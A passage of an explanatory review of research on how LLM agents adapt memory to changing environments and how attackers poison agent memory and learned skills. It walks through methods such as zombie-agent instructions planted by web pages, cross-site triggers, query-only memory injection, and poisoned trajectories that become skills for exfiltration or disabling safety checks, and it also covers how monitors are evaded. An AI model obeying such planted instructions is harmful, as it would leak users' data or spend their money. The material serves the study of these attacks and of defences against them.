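The main experiments compared agents with and without GLOVE as their environment changed. One used WebShop, a simulated online store. After the agent pressed the buy button, an advertisement page appeared with several buttons, only one of which completed the purchase. Once the agent had learned which button worked, the researchers made a different button the working one, and later changed it again. The other experiment used FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The researchers moved the holes twice.

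The table shows success rates over 20 attempts with GPT-4o. Plain memory retrieves past experiences without checking them, while MemoryBank gradually gives less weight to older ones.

| Memory | WebShop: before / after first change / after second | FrozenLake: before / after first change / after second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% / 5% / 0% | 0% / 5% / 0% |
| Plain | 85% / 0% / 0% | 85% / 0% / 0% |
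| Plain with GLOVE | 85% / 85% / 95% | 80% / 75% / 80% |
| MemoryBank | 85% / 20% / 20% | 80% / 0% / 45% |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100% / 90% / 85% | 80% / 70% / 65% |

Plain memory made the agent much more successful until the environment changed, after which the agent failed every time. Showing the agent the full record of an earlier successful purchase at every step raised its success rate in the original shop to 95%, but the rate still fell to zero after each change. The agent without memory did almost as badly, so discarding all old memories would not have solved the problem either.

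Because twenty attempts is a small sample, Yin and Du repeated the FrozenLake test ten times with another model, Qwen3-30B. After the first change, which was milder for this model, the agent with plain memory and the one with GLOVE each succeeded in 160 of 200 attempts. After the second change, the agent with plain memory succeeded in none of 200, while the one with GLOVE succeeded in 150. GLOVE therefore made a large difference only when the old memory had become badly misleading.

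A simpler way to keep memory up to date is to store only the latest result of each action. Yin and Du tested a baseline that does this, called LatestOverwrite, and found that it could get stuck. It never moved down in the 381 actions after the second change, because it had learned to avoid doing so. The agent updates a memory only when it repeats the action, so if it avoids a route it remembers as blocked, it cannot find out that the route has reopened.

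In other tests, GLOVE could detect the change only through the reward the agent received. One WebShop task asked for a product in a warm colour, and the correct choice changed from yellow to red while the instructions and pages stayed the same. After the change, GPT-4o scored 87.5 without memory, 75 with plain memory and 93.8 with plain memory and GLOVE. Yin and Du point out that no method that learns from experience can detect a change that affects neither the results the agent sees nor its feedback.

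GLOVE did not always help. In FrozenLake, an agent using Grok-3 and a memory system called Voyager succeeded 95% of the time after the first change without GLOVE, but only 70% with it. The researchers suggest that unnecessary probing may have disrupted an agent that was already performing well. Some small models also had trouble using the corrected memories. In WebShop, adding GLOVE to a MemoryBank agent increased its interactions over 20 attempts from 128 to 254 after the first change, and from 136 to 419 after the second. Direct probes accounted for 86 and 151 of these interactions, respectively.

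### Whether models notice changes on their own

GLOVE's software compares new results with old ones, so the language model doesn't have to. The models in these experiments were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model might detect a change on its own. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight newer models, although none was its developer's most capable.

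The test has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each one, the agent handles 96 cases and chooses one of four responses to each, ranging from mild to strong. Eight numbers describe each case, and a hidden rule uses three of them to determine which response is best. The agent can make up cases and see how well each response would score, and it decides how often to do this. Around the middle of the episode, the rule changes without warning. A different number replaces one of the three, and one of the remaining two starts to have the opposite effect.

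On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. The other models ranged from 52.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 8.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Six models had learned to do clearly better than chance before the rule changed. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points as soon as it changed, and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level at the end of the episode.

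The researchers also asked the agents which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at identifying what had changed, scoring 63.7 out of 100, and GPT-6 Sol was second with 47.6. In 36.3% of episodes, agents gave exactly the same answer both times. They were particularly poor at noticing reversals, identifying only 10.8% of them.

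Making the agents explore more did not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues required seven of the models to probe regularly, the average number of different probes per episode rose from about 43 to 63, but accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points. Keeping earlier cases and their results in view raised accuracy by 10.3 points, which suggests that the agents used evidence better than they gathered it. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which almost stopped repeating old probes and became less accurate, perhaps because it trusted results from before the change.

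An agent may keep an outdated rule even after a well-chosen probe contradicts it. In a production-scheduling episode, GPT-6 Sol tried two cases that differed only in whether a production line was speeding up or slowing down. The scores showed that a faster-improving line now called for stronger intervention, the reverse of the original rule. At the end of the episode, the agent still reported the rule in its original direction.

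Agents that use software tools can also be slow to adjust. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed which commands worked during a task and counted how often agents kept using the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 used old commands 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Lasting memory usually reduced such mistakes, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they rose from 2.38 to 2.76 per task.

This slowness does not protect an agent from attack, because an agent that is slow to accept an attacker's change may be just as slow to drop what it learned from that change after the attacker has gone.

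### Probing a page that an attacker controls

Every probe in AdaExploreBench returns the true scores. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) tests when an agent should probe, and its probes also reveal the true value of whatever the agent checks, though each uses one step. Yin and Du tested GLOVE only on changes that nobody had designed to mislead an agent. None of these experiments measures how GLOVE performs against an attacker, so the following analysis is inferred from GLOVE's rules.

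Suppose the attacker owns the shop's payment page and makes the usual button fail so that the agent will turn to a more expensive seller. The unexpected failures cause GLOVE to probe the page, and every probe fails too. After 220 probes, the agent has a precise estimate of how the attacker's version of the page behaves. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only an accurate estimate of the environment's current behaviour, regardless of who caused that behaviour or why. GLOVE then deletes the legitimate records, including the evidence that the usual button once worked. If the page is deterministic, a single probe is enough to cause this deletion.

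Repeated tests protect the agent only if the attacker might fail to interfere with some of them. Suppose GLOVE waits for three surprises in a row, and the attacker has a 1/4 chance of tampering with each visit, independently of the others. The probability that the attacker tampers with the next three visits is (1/4)³, or 1/64. If the attacker owns the page, the probability is 1, because they can tamper with every visit.

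An attacker who controls the page for one week in every four also tampers with a quarter of visits in the long run. However, an agent that makes its three attempts within a few minutes will almost always make all three in the same week. The probability that all three are false is then about 1/4, 16 times as high as with independent tampering. Spacing the attempts at least a week apart would solve this, but the agent would adapt more slowly. If the attacker controls the page permanently, waiting doesn't help, and the agent needs evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control.

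An attacker may not have to pass the surprise test, since GLOVE applies it only when a matching record exists. When the printer-paper agent finds a new page behind a menu, it has no record of that page, so it stores the first result without testing it. In a web shop, matching also depends on details that the page supplies, so the page's owner can change them to make a familiar situation look new.

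The independence assumption may also fail because the attacker can see the agent's behaviour. Repeated identical clicks are easy to recognise as a test, and a page can respond to them differently from ordinary visits. The agent would then learn only how the page behaves during tests.

GLOVE can still shorten the effect of some attacks. If the attacker teaches the agent a false route that stops working when the attacker leaves, the next failure is surprising, and probing corrects the memory. A false lesson that a legitimate button doesn't work is likely to last longer, because the agent has the same problem as LatestOverwrite. GLOVE also has nothing to trigger a re-test of the expensive seller if orders there keep going through, because the agent overpays without seeing a surprising result.

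The slower mode has a different weakness. It suppresses the old memory once something contradicts it, although it doesn't immediately accept the attacker's version. An attacker may therefore be able to make the agent abandon a good route before it has reliable evidence for another. Whether the agent later learns the right lesson depends on where the safe evidence comes from. The office's bank statement would be a better check than an account history on the same compromised site, which would be a poor one.

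Yin and Du recognised some of these dangers. In their January 2026 version, they warned about environment poisoning and also cautioned that agents could gradually collect lessons that work well for their own task but harm their surroundings. They called for fixed safeguards that take priority over anything an agent learns. In the revised version's discussion of broader impact, they do not mention environment poisoning, but they do say that relative truth cannot replace safety requirements or human preferences. They describe GLOVE there as a way to make agents more reliable, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

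### The hazards of probing

A probe can do harm even when its result is accurate, because it is also an action. Testing a payment button ten times could place ten orders, and testing a delete command could destroy a file. Yin and Du warn of unwanted actions and extra costs, and recommend that a person approve anything irreversible.

Attackers can exploit the extra work that probing requires. A page that changes its behaviour each time the agent finishes probing could trigger another round of tests. Rapid switching would be less effective, because GLOVE would record both results as normal and neither would trigger new tests. Probing also shows the page's owner which changes trigger tests and how long they last.

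*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) avoids side effects by separating checks from the task. After the agent has finished, a second agent reviews what it might save to memory and can use read-only tools to check anything uncertain. For example, it might repeat a database search to see whether an apparent pattern holds for other records. If it has no safe way to read the relevant information, it relies only on the record of the task. Because the tools are read-only, a check can't accidentally place an order or delete data, but checking a hostile page still returns whatever the attacker put there.

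*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes an agent that considers how reliable each check is and what resources it takes before acting on a memory. If an assumption behind an action has no available check, the agent can decline to act. The printer-paper agent, for example, would leave that order for a person to place. This is a minor inconvenience if it happens occasionally, but if it happened after every change to the shop's website, the office would lose much of the benefit of an agent that adapts.

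## Web pages that plant lasting instructions in an agent's memory

GLOVE can correct a memory about what an action does, because the agent can repeat the action and compare the results. It cannot correct a stored instruction this way. Suppose a hostile page gets an agent to remember to send a copy of every conversation to a certain address. Each copy is delivered as expected, so the agent never re-tests the memory.

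Yang and colleagues studied how a page can plant such an instruction. They call an agent that carries one a zombie agent, after the hijacked computers in a botnet. In the first phase of their attack, infection, the agent opens a hostile page while doing ordinary work, and its update step writes the page's instruction into long-term memory. In the second, the trigger phase, which may come much later, the user gives the agent an unrelated task. The agent loads the instruction from memory into the text its model reads, then obeys it. The agent can still do the work the user asked for, so the user may notice nothing in either phase.

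*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an office example. A user gives an agent a document and asks about it, but the document also contains an unrelated rule. If the agent stores the rule, it may later add the attacker's account as a guest when the user asks it to create a calendar event.

For a planted instruction to do harm in a later task, the agent has to read it, store it, retrieve it and obey it. The overall chance is the product of four probabilities:

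$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{stored} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If an agent had a 50% chance each of reading, storing, retrieving and following a planted instruction, the attack would succeed in about 6% of tasks. An experiment that guarantees the first three steps would measure a 50% success rate for the same agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tests two of these steps separately. Its benchmark first checks the memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase, then checks in a new session whether the instruction affects the agent's answer.

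### Surviving deletion and selection

Whether deletion or retrieval is the main obstacle for the attacker depends on the type of memory.

Deletion matters most for a sliding window, which Yang and colleagues write as:

$$M_{j+1} = \text{Truncate}(M_j \oplus C_j,\ L)$$

Here ⊕ appends the latest session to the memory, and L is the memory's maximum length. If the window holds ten sessions, an ordinary injected instruction disappears after about ten more. In this design, the zombie instruction lasts longer because it makes the agent return to the attacker's page and pick up a fresh copy before the old one drops out. Blocking the page would therefore probably end the infection once newer text had filled the window.

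A searchable database keeps old entries, but the agent may not retrieve them during an unrelated task. The attack therefore stores many copies of its instructions, each surrounded by text about a different common subject, so that at least one is likely to resemble whatever the user asks next.

### How often the attack worked

Yang and colleagues tested agents that could search the web, read pages and run commands on a computer. The agents used Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, both much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers first gave the agents bait tasks that led them to the hostile page, then 20 unrelated web tasks. They counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's command during the unrelated tasks and averaged the results over three runs.

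Agents with sliding-window memory went through three bait tasks. The planted instruction was still in the window after every later task, whereas ordinary injected instructions eventually disappeared. Agents with a database of 3,000 entries went through 300 bait tasks, which left about 240 copies of the instruction in the database, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When an agent retrieved 50 entries for a new task, about 23 of them were planted, even though the copies made up only about 8% of the database.

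The database result is less worrying for most users because it took 300 bait tasks, and an attacker who can only publish a page would have to wait for the agent to visit it many times. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that the attack needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. A filter for exact duplicates might miss the copies because their surrounding text differs, but one that compares meanings would have a better chance. The objection doesn't apply to the sliding window, where three bait tasks were enough. Yang and colleagues also describe a medical agent and a shopping agent that are infected by a single visit, but only as illustrations, without success rates.

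### Memories that hold a summary

Attacks succeeded most often, about 77% of the time, when agents stored their history word for word. The success rate fell to about 12% when agents stored a written reflection on each session, and to between about 3% and 15% when they stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues argue that this reduction is not a valid defence, because an agent that still carries out the attacker's command up to 15% of the time can turn that command into a permanent rule.

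Even a low rate can matter over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 12% chance of obeying in each task, it would obey at least once in 20 tasks with this probability:

$$1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 0.92$$

However, the chances are probably not independent across tasks. A summary that leaves out the instruction protects every later task, so an average of 12% could come from a few heavily infected agents and many clean ones. An agent that visited the hostile page once would presumably also be safer than one that visited it hundreds of times. A reduction from 77% to 12% is substantial, so it seems too strict to say that summarising is no defence.

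Attackers can adapt, which is the better reason not to rely on summaries to remove planted text. Yang and colleagues think the summaries sometimes dropped the planted text because it was wordy and looked like noise. A short factual claim looks much more like something an agent ought to remember, and it doesn't have to include an order. In an attack by Torres and colleagues, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim and later sends the colleague's messages to the attacker. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* gives a similar example, in which a network guide presents an attacker's login page as part of the normal procedure.

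Torres and colleagues tested their attack on five agents with four models. On average, the harmful content survived in memory about 98% of the time and affected a later task about 60% of the time. The agents they consider may store an email as a summary, a list of facts, a record of actions or the full text. If each agent counted equally towards the 98% average, even the most resistant one must have stored the content at least about 90% of the time. Summarising may therefore remove many hostile commands but let false facts through.

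### Why single-session defences miss stored instructions

Most prompt-based defences try to stop a model from obeying a page it is currently reading. Yang and colleagues tested three of them. One repeated the user's task after the outside text, so that the model read the task last. Another warned the model that someone might try to change its task. The third placed marks around the web page and told the model never to follow instructions between them. Each defence lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60%.

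The third defence put marks around the web page but not around the retrieved memory. Once stored, the hostile instruction came back as unmarked text, next to notes that the agent was supposed to use. The test shows that this version fails, but not whether marking the memory as well would work. Marking the memory would also have a drawback, because saved procedures are instructions too, and an agent that refused to follow anything in its memory could not use a payment route it had learned last month.

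Scanning the current page can also miss the attack, because the agent may have read the malicious page weeks before it follows the planted instructions, and the current page may be harmless. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, keeping outside data separate from instructions when the agent writes or reads memory, and checking any tool use that a memory influences.

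### From one website to another

A stored record can also carry an attack from one site to another. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) call their version of this attack eTAMP in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*. The attacker can post text on a site that accepts contributions, such as a product description in a shop or a message in a forum, but cannot edit the agent's memory and doesn't know what the user will ask next.

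Suppose the office agent buys printer paper from a seller who has hidden an instruction in the product description. The instruction applies only on a certain forum, so the purchase goes through normally. Later, the office asks the agent to look for reviews of the paper on that forum. The agent retrieves its record of the purchase, which includes the full text of the product page, and follows the instruction by posting a glowing review of the seller. Restricting the agent to the site it needs for each task would not help, because it picks up the instruction while shopping and is allowed to use the forum when it acts on it.

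The researchers tested six models on about 280 pairs of tasks, using private copies of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. In some tests, they made the second site unreliable by dropping clicks and garbling text. The attack succeeded in up to 32.5% of pairs with GPT-5-mini, 23.4% with GPT-5.2 and 19.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-5-mini result came from tests that combined an unreliable site with an instruction that took effect when the agent was struggling. With a plain instruction and a working site, the attack succeeded in only 4.6% of pairs.

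Zou and colleagues call this frustration exploitation. When an agent's clicks do nothing, it looks for another way to proceed, and the instructions planted in its memory seem to offer one. In their threat model, the attacker controls only text on the first site and can't cause faults on the second. But slow networks and confusing pages are common enough that an attacker could wait for them to occur.

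GPT-5.2 was vulnerable even on a working site, where an instruction that posed as an official message succeeded in 42.9% of pairs that went from the forum to the classified-ads site and in about 13% to 14% of the other pairs. With GPT-5-mini, the same kind of instruction worked in 2.5% of all pairs. GPT-5-mini was more vulnerable for posting reviews in the forum under faulty conditions, where the attack succeeded in 53.4% of pairs, compared with 9.5% for GPT-5.2. Zou and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not necessarily safer. Their results also show that a model's resistance to one version of an attack does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

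These rates don't account for some of the obstacles an attacker would face. In the main tests, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the record of the first task. When they let agents browse freely instead, the agents came across the text in about 58% to 78% of first tasks, and the plain instruction's success rate with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 19.5% to 13.5%. The researchers also inserted the record into the second task themselves. They paired tasks on similar subjects, so retrieval was plausible, but they did not measure how often a real memory system would retrieve the record. All the records were raw histories, so the study gives no evidence about agents that summarise their histories.

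### A user who poisons a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on a shared memory by an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers.

The attacker wants the agent to answer questions about one thing with information about another, so that a doctor who asks for patient A's prescriptions might receive patient B's. The attacker starts with a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation for why the agent should consult patient B's data. The agent includes this explanation in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier reasoning as an example, so it needs less prompting to repeat the mistake. Eventually the attacker can leave out the explanation, and the agent's memory contains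 an ordinary question followed by the false reasoning. That question closely resembles what a doctor would ask, so the agent is likely to retrieve the record when a doctor asks about patient A.

The researchers tested a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, all with GPT-4 and two of them also with GPT-4o. For each pair of terms to be swapped, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of attack questions and for 76.8% of later test questions from other users. The rate for other users' questions ranged from 57.0% for patient records in the MIMIC-III database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. With the older GPT-4, the rate for the shopping agent was 77.4%.

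Performance on unrelated questions hardly changed for the shopping and health-record agents, so their users would have little reason to suspect anything. The question-answering agent's performance on such questions fell by 10 points, perhaps because the poisoned records displaced useful examples.

Researchers disagree about how realistic it is for users to share an agent's memory. Zou and colleagues consider it unrealistic because users typically have their own. Dong and colleagues say that agents commonly share records because they need many examples to work well. Each view can be right for some products. A personal assistant has little reason to mix its owner's memories with a stranger's, but coworkers who share an office agent may want it to learn from all of them.

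### False records of success

An attacker can also disguise unsafe methods as ones that have worked before. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits agents' tendency to imitate past tasks recorded as successful. The planted records describe ordinary data-analysis jobs completed with unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks or sending files to an outside server, with each method labeled safe and validated. Any similar job can lead the agent to retrieve these records, so the attack needs no special trigger word or website. If the agent converts successful records into reusable skills, the unsafe behavior could become even more persistent.

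The attack begins with a document that looks like normal project instructions but contains code. The agent runs the code, which creates a memory of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. Srivastava and He tested this with DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, using GPT-4o. For each job, the agent combined the three records closest in wording with the three closest in meaning. Over 12 jobs, 23 of the 48 records it retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory.

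This measures how often the agent saw the bad examples, not how often it copied them. The researchers also wrote the poisoned records, the harmless ones and the 12 test jobs, so an agent with a real work history might retrieve fewer of the poisoned records. They acknowledge that the attacker needs to know which documents the agent will read. The attack also assumes that the agent runs code from those documents, which is an even stronger assumption because the attacker could use that code to steal files immediately. For such an agent, memory poisoning mainly makes an existing security problem last longer.

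The table shows which steps of each attack the researchers measured. MINJA's success rate combines retrieval and obedience.

| Attack | Agent reads the text | Agent stores it | Agent retrieves it | Agent obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie agents | Arranged with bait tasks | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| eTAMP | Arranged in the main tests | Assumed | Assumed | Measured |
| MINJA | Certain, because the attacker sends it | Measured | Measured together with obedience | Measured together with retrieval |
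| MemoryGraft | Assumed | Arranged by running code | Measured | Not measured |

### Correct records that compete with poisoned ones

Whether an agent retrieves a planted record also depends on what else is in its memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA achieved its high success rates under idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory. The attacker sent two attack questions, and the agent retrieved up to three records when it answered the test question. Across 50 versions, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to what Dong and colleagues found for patient records.

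The researchers then put six correct records into memory before the attack, four about general health questions and two about the targeted patient. The success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

The correct records seem to have protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they mostly kept the agent from retrieving the planted records. The agent compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A planted record that mentions a second patient's number is further from an ordinary question than a correct record that mentions only one. With Llama, almost every injection still succeeded, but the model gave the right answer. Sunil and colleagues suggest that it followed the pattern of the correct examples.

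Sending four attack questions instead of two made no significant difference, but retrieving more records helped the attacker:

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

With six correct records and four attack questions in memory, an agent that retrieved ten records would have seen all of them. Even then, the attack worked less often than it had with no correct records. Correct examples can therefore reduce the attack's success even after the agent has retrieved the poisoned ones, as well as making that retrieval less likely.

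Sunil and colleagues used only one pair of patients and one test question. They also used weaker models than Dong and colleagues did and measured similarity differently. Some of their percentages don't match any whole number of successes out of 50, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the size of the fall.

The original tests were less idealised than the criticism suggests. Dong and colleagues had already mixed their attack questions with harmless ones. As the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for MIMIC-III patient records, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent. However, their harmless questions did not concern the patient or product under attack. The important change in the later study was to add correct records about the same patient.

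A large memory may therefore offer only limited protection. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but records about other patients may not protect someone admitted this morning, for whom the attacker's record could be the closest match. The zombie attack succeeded in a database of 3,000 entries, although it took 300 bait tasks to fill enough of it. An attacker would do best to choose a subject the agent has little experience with, such as a new supplier or a page that has just changed.

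An agent that adapts well may create such gaps itself. If an attacker's change to a site leads GLOVE to replace its old records, the agent loses the correct ones that would have competed with the attacker's. Archiving the old records and marking them as out of date would let the agent or a person compare them with the new ones before an important action.

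## Poisoned experience that becomes a reusable skill

Most of the memory attacks described so far work only while the planted record stays in memory. Many agents also turn their records into skills, which they store separately. If an agent has learned a harmful skill from a poisoned record, deleting the record leaves the skill in place.

### From a record to a skill

Suppose the printer-paper agent has ordered supplies from three shops. Its records are full of prices and page layouts that won't help in a fourth shop, so a language model turns them into a general procedure for ordering supplies. The agent's software stores this procedure as a skill, with a short name and description. When the office next needs toner, a router compares the task with the stored skills and gives the agent the ones that seem to fit.

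Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, write the process as:

$$s = \pi_T(\pi_L(e)), \qquad \text{selected skills} = \pi_R(q, \mathcal{S})$$

Here, e is a recorded experience that π_L loads and π_T transforms into a skill s. The router π_R uses only the new task q and the skill library 𝒮, so it doesn't need the original record.

Turning experience into a skill can stop an attack if the model drops the harmful step, much as summaries dropped many planted commands in the zombie-agent experiments. It can also help the attacker if the model rewrites the step in neutral language. Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested which happens. Their attacker can get a poisoned record into the agent's experience, perhaps through a web page or a shared pool, but cannot edit the skill library.

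### How extraction hides harmful steps

The researchers gave the same 150 trajectories to two systems: SkillX, which breaks trajectories into small skills, and Anything2Skill, which compiles documents and other records into longer ones. In 65 trajectories, a harmful action was part of a task that sounded legitimate, such as a backup that sent the user's song library to an outside address. Another 65 had openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean. The harmful actions included leaking data, collecting passwords and making unauthorised payments. A single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, extracted the skills, selected them for tasks and judged whether they were malicious, so the results may not hold for other models.

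The table shows how often the model flagged the disguised trajectories and the skills extracted from them.

| System | Trajectories that produced a skill | Trajectories flagged | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, document mode | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, conversation mode | 10.8% | 100% | 28.6% |

The SkillX result probably overstates how much harm extraction hides from the judge. SkillX turned 65 trajectories into 264 skills, about four per trajectory, and some of those skills may be harmless. In the backup example, one skill retrieved the songs and another emailed them, and a judge would be right to clear the first. If each trajectory produced one harmful skill and the judge caught them all, it would still flag only about 25% of the skills. Document mode is a fairer test because it produced 30 skills from 27 trajectories,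 and detection still fell by more than half.

Reassuring names and descriptions explain part of the fall. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their content, but 10.0% when also given these labels. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 46.7% and 26.7%. Hiding the labels from a reviewer would help, but even without them this judge missed more than half of the skills in both cases.

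Conversation mode produced skills from only 7 of the 65 disguised trajectories because it ignores the agent's turns, which contained the harmful actions, and rejects one-off tasks in which the user stated no lasting rule. Most of the seven presented a backdoor as error recovery, which sounds like a reusable procedure. Learning only from the user's messages would protect an agent less well against a malicious user, who can put the harmful procedure in those messages. It would also prevent the printer-paper agent from learning a new payment route it had found by itself.

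### Selection and persistence

A stored skill becomes part of what an agent can do once the router can select it for new tasks. Ying and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the router selected a skill that their detectors classed as a policy violation. The detectors were the model judge and a list of suspicious text patterns. The attack succeeded in 56.2% of 32 tasks with SkillX and 89.2% of 65 tasks with Anything2Skill. These results cover only the routing stage, and no skill took data or money from a real service. In a small additional test, the agent wrote code containing dangerous calls for three of four poisoned tasks and neither of two clean ones.

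The contents of both skill libraries made the attack easier. SkillX's router chose among 305 skills from poisoned trajectories and 51 from clean ones. All 30 skills in the Anything2Skill library came from poisoned trajectories, so its search could return only malicious skills. It also returned one for 95% of clean tasks, compared with 20% for SkillX.

Another problem is that the success measure relies on the detectors, so a harmful skill that both detectors missed could not count as a successful attack. Combining the low detection rates with the high success rates therefore can't show how often the agent selected a harmful skill that had escaped detection.

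To test persistence, the researchers ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions. The attack succeeded in 68% of tasks when the agent saw the poisoned trajectory, 40% when it used the extracted skills, and 32% when it used those skills after the researchers had deleted the trajectories. The reported 80% persistence rate is 32% divided by 40%, or eight tasks compared with ten. The router doesn't use the trajectories, so even this small difference may be chance. To end such an attack, an operator has to trace and remove the derived skills as well as the trajectories.

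### Tests of review and monitoring

Ying and colleagues tested a review that blocks suspicious skills before they are stored and a monitor that blocks actions matching certain text patterns. In 15 attack tasks with SkillX, the attack succeeded once with the review, never with the monitor, and twice with both together.

The review worked surprisingly well considering it blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned skills. The success measure may explain part of this, since removing the skills that a judge flags also removes the ones most likely to count as successful attacks. The monitor's perfect score is also weak evidence, because an attack that succeeded 18% of the time would still fail in all 15 tasks in about one of every 20 experiments. The researchers also did not measure how often the SkillX monitor blocked legitimate actions.

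They suggest that the two defences interfered with each other. In their account, the review removed some skills, so the router chose different ones, and the monitor had no patterns for the resulting actions. This could happen in a real system, but a difference of one or two tasks is too small to show that it happened here.

With Anything2Skill, the original 16 patterns left the attack's success rate at 85% because extraction had replaced blunt wording with neutral phrases. The researchers then added 38 patterns based on what the monitor had missed, which lowered the rate to 20%. Adding the review lowered it to 5%. These results are weak evidence of how well the defenses would work against new attacks, because the researchers had already seen the wording they were trying to catch.

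### Repetition in a shared pool

Most of the trajectories in these experiments were malicious, which an outsider could rarely arrange. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) tests an attacker who supplies only a few malicious ones. Its main target is SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users. A language model called the evolver compares the sessions with the current skills and decides whether to refine a skill, create a new one or change nothing. Every user then receives any changes. The attacker is an ordinary user, perhaps with several accounts, who can read the public skills but not other people's sessions.

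Each trial used 30 sessions on spreadsheet tasks, three of them poisoned. The attacker wanted the spreadsheet skill to include one of four behaviours: sending data out, deleting source files, changing where software packages come from, or turning off safety checks. Across six models, the evolver wrote the behaviour into the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B added the behaviour in every trial.

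The number of poisoned sessions mattered more than their share of the pool. In batches of 30, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned session, 21 with two, and all 25 with three. With three in a batch of 100, about the same share as one in 30, it still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. The evolver is designed to ignore accidents and keep recurring patterns, so an attacker can exploit it by contributing the same pattern several times. GLOVE has a similar weakness, because the several surprises it waits for can all come from the same hostile page.

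The attack also worked more often when the behaviour looked useful. It succeeded in all 25 trials when the sessions made the behaviour seem necessary for the task, but in only 8 when the behaviour appeared at one isolated point.

These trials measured only what the evolver wrote, and no agent carried out the behaviour. For safety, the researchers used harmless stand-ins, such as deleting files only from a temporary test folder. An evolver might be more reluctant to write a skill that deletes a user's real files. The researchers also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, although those checks don't test whether a source is trustworthy.

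Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tried a defence that checks the evidence for a lesson before the evolver can add it to a skill. It requires support from at least three users and three different groups of sessions, rejects lessons that depend mostly on one source, and penalises sessions with similar wording. The defence reduced the attack's successes from 25 of 25 trials to none, and it accepted the one legitimate lesson they tested. However, all the poisoned evidence came from a single group, so an attacker with several convincing accounts might still pass the check. One legitimate lesson is also too few to estimate how many useful lessons the defence would reject.

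A poisoned skill could eventually create its own supporting evidence. Agents that follow it will produce new sessions containing the same behaviour. Those sessions will come from many honest users, so a check that only counts users could count these sessions as independent support. The experiments stopped after one update, so they don't show how often this would happen.

### Lessons from failed tasks

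Some systems also learn from failures by looking for what would have prevented them. If the printer-paper agent fails to place an order because it skipped a required form, it should learn to complete the form next time. An attacker can exploit this by making a failure look as if it happened because the agent skipped a harmful step.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this with Trace2Skill, which uses separate language-model analysts for successful and failed tasks and then merges their lessons. Each trial included 27 ordinary failures and three poisoned ones. The harmful behaviour entered the final skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%), less often than with SkillClaw.

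The attack's success depended on whether the harmful behaviour could pass for a repair. Deleting source files succeeded in 82.7% of trials and changing the package source in 77.3%, but turning off safety checks succeeded in only 18.7%. With SkillClaw, turning off safety checks was the most successful of the four behaviours, at 97.3%. Testing a system against one kind of harmful behaviour may therefore give a misleading picture of how safe it is against others.

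An attacker can also start with tasks that really succeeded. *SkillPoison* (2026) argues that ordinary attack records are poor material for skills, because extractors usually keep behaviour that repeated successful runs support. According to *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), the SkillPoison attack removes the conditions under which a successful procedure was appropriate. The agent then learns an overly general skill that can do harm when applied elsewhere.

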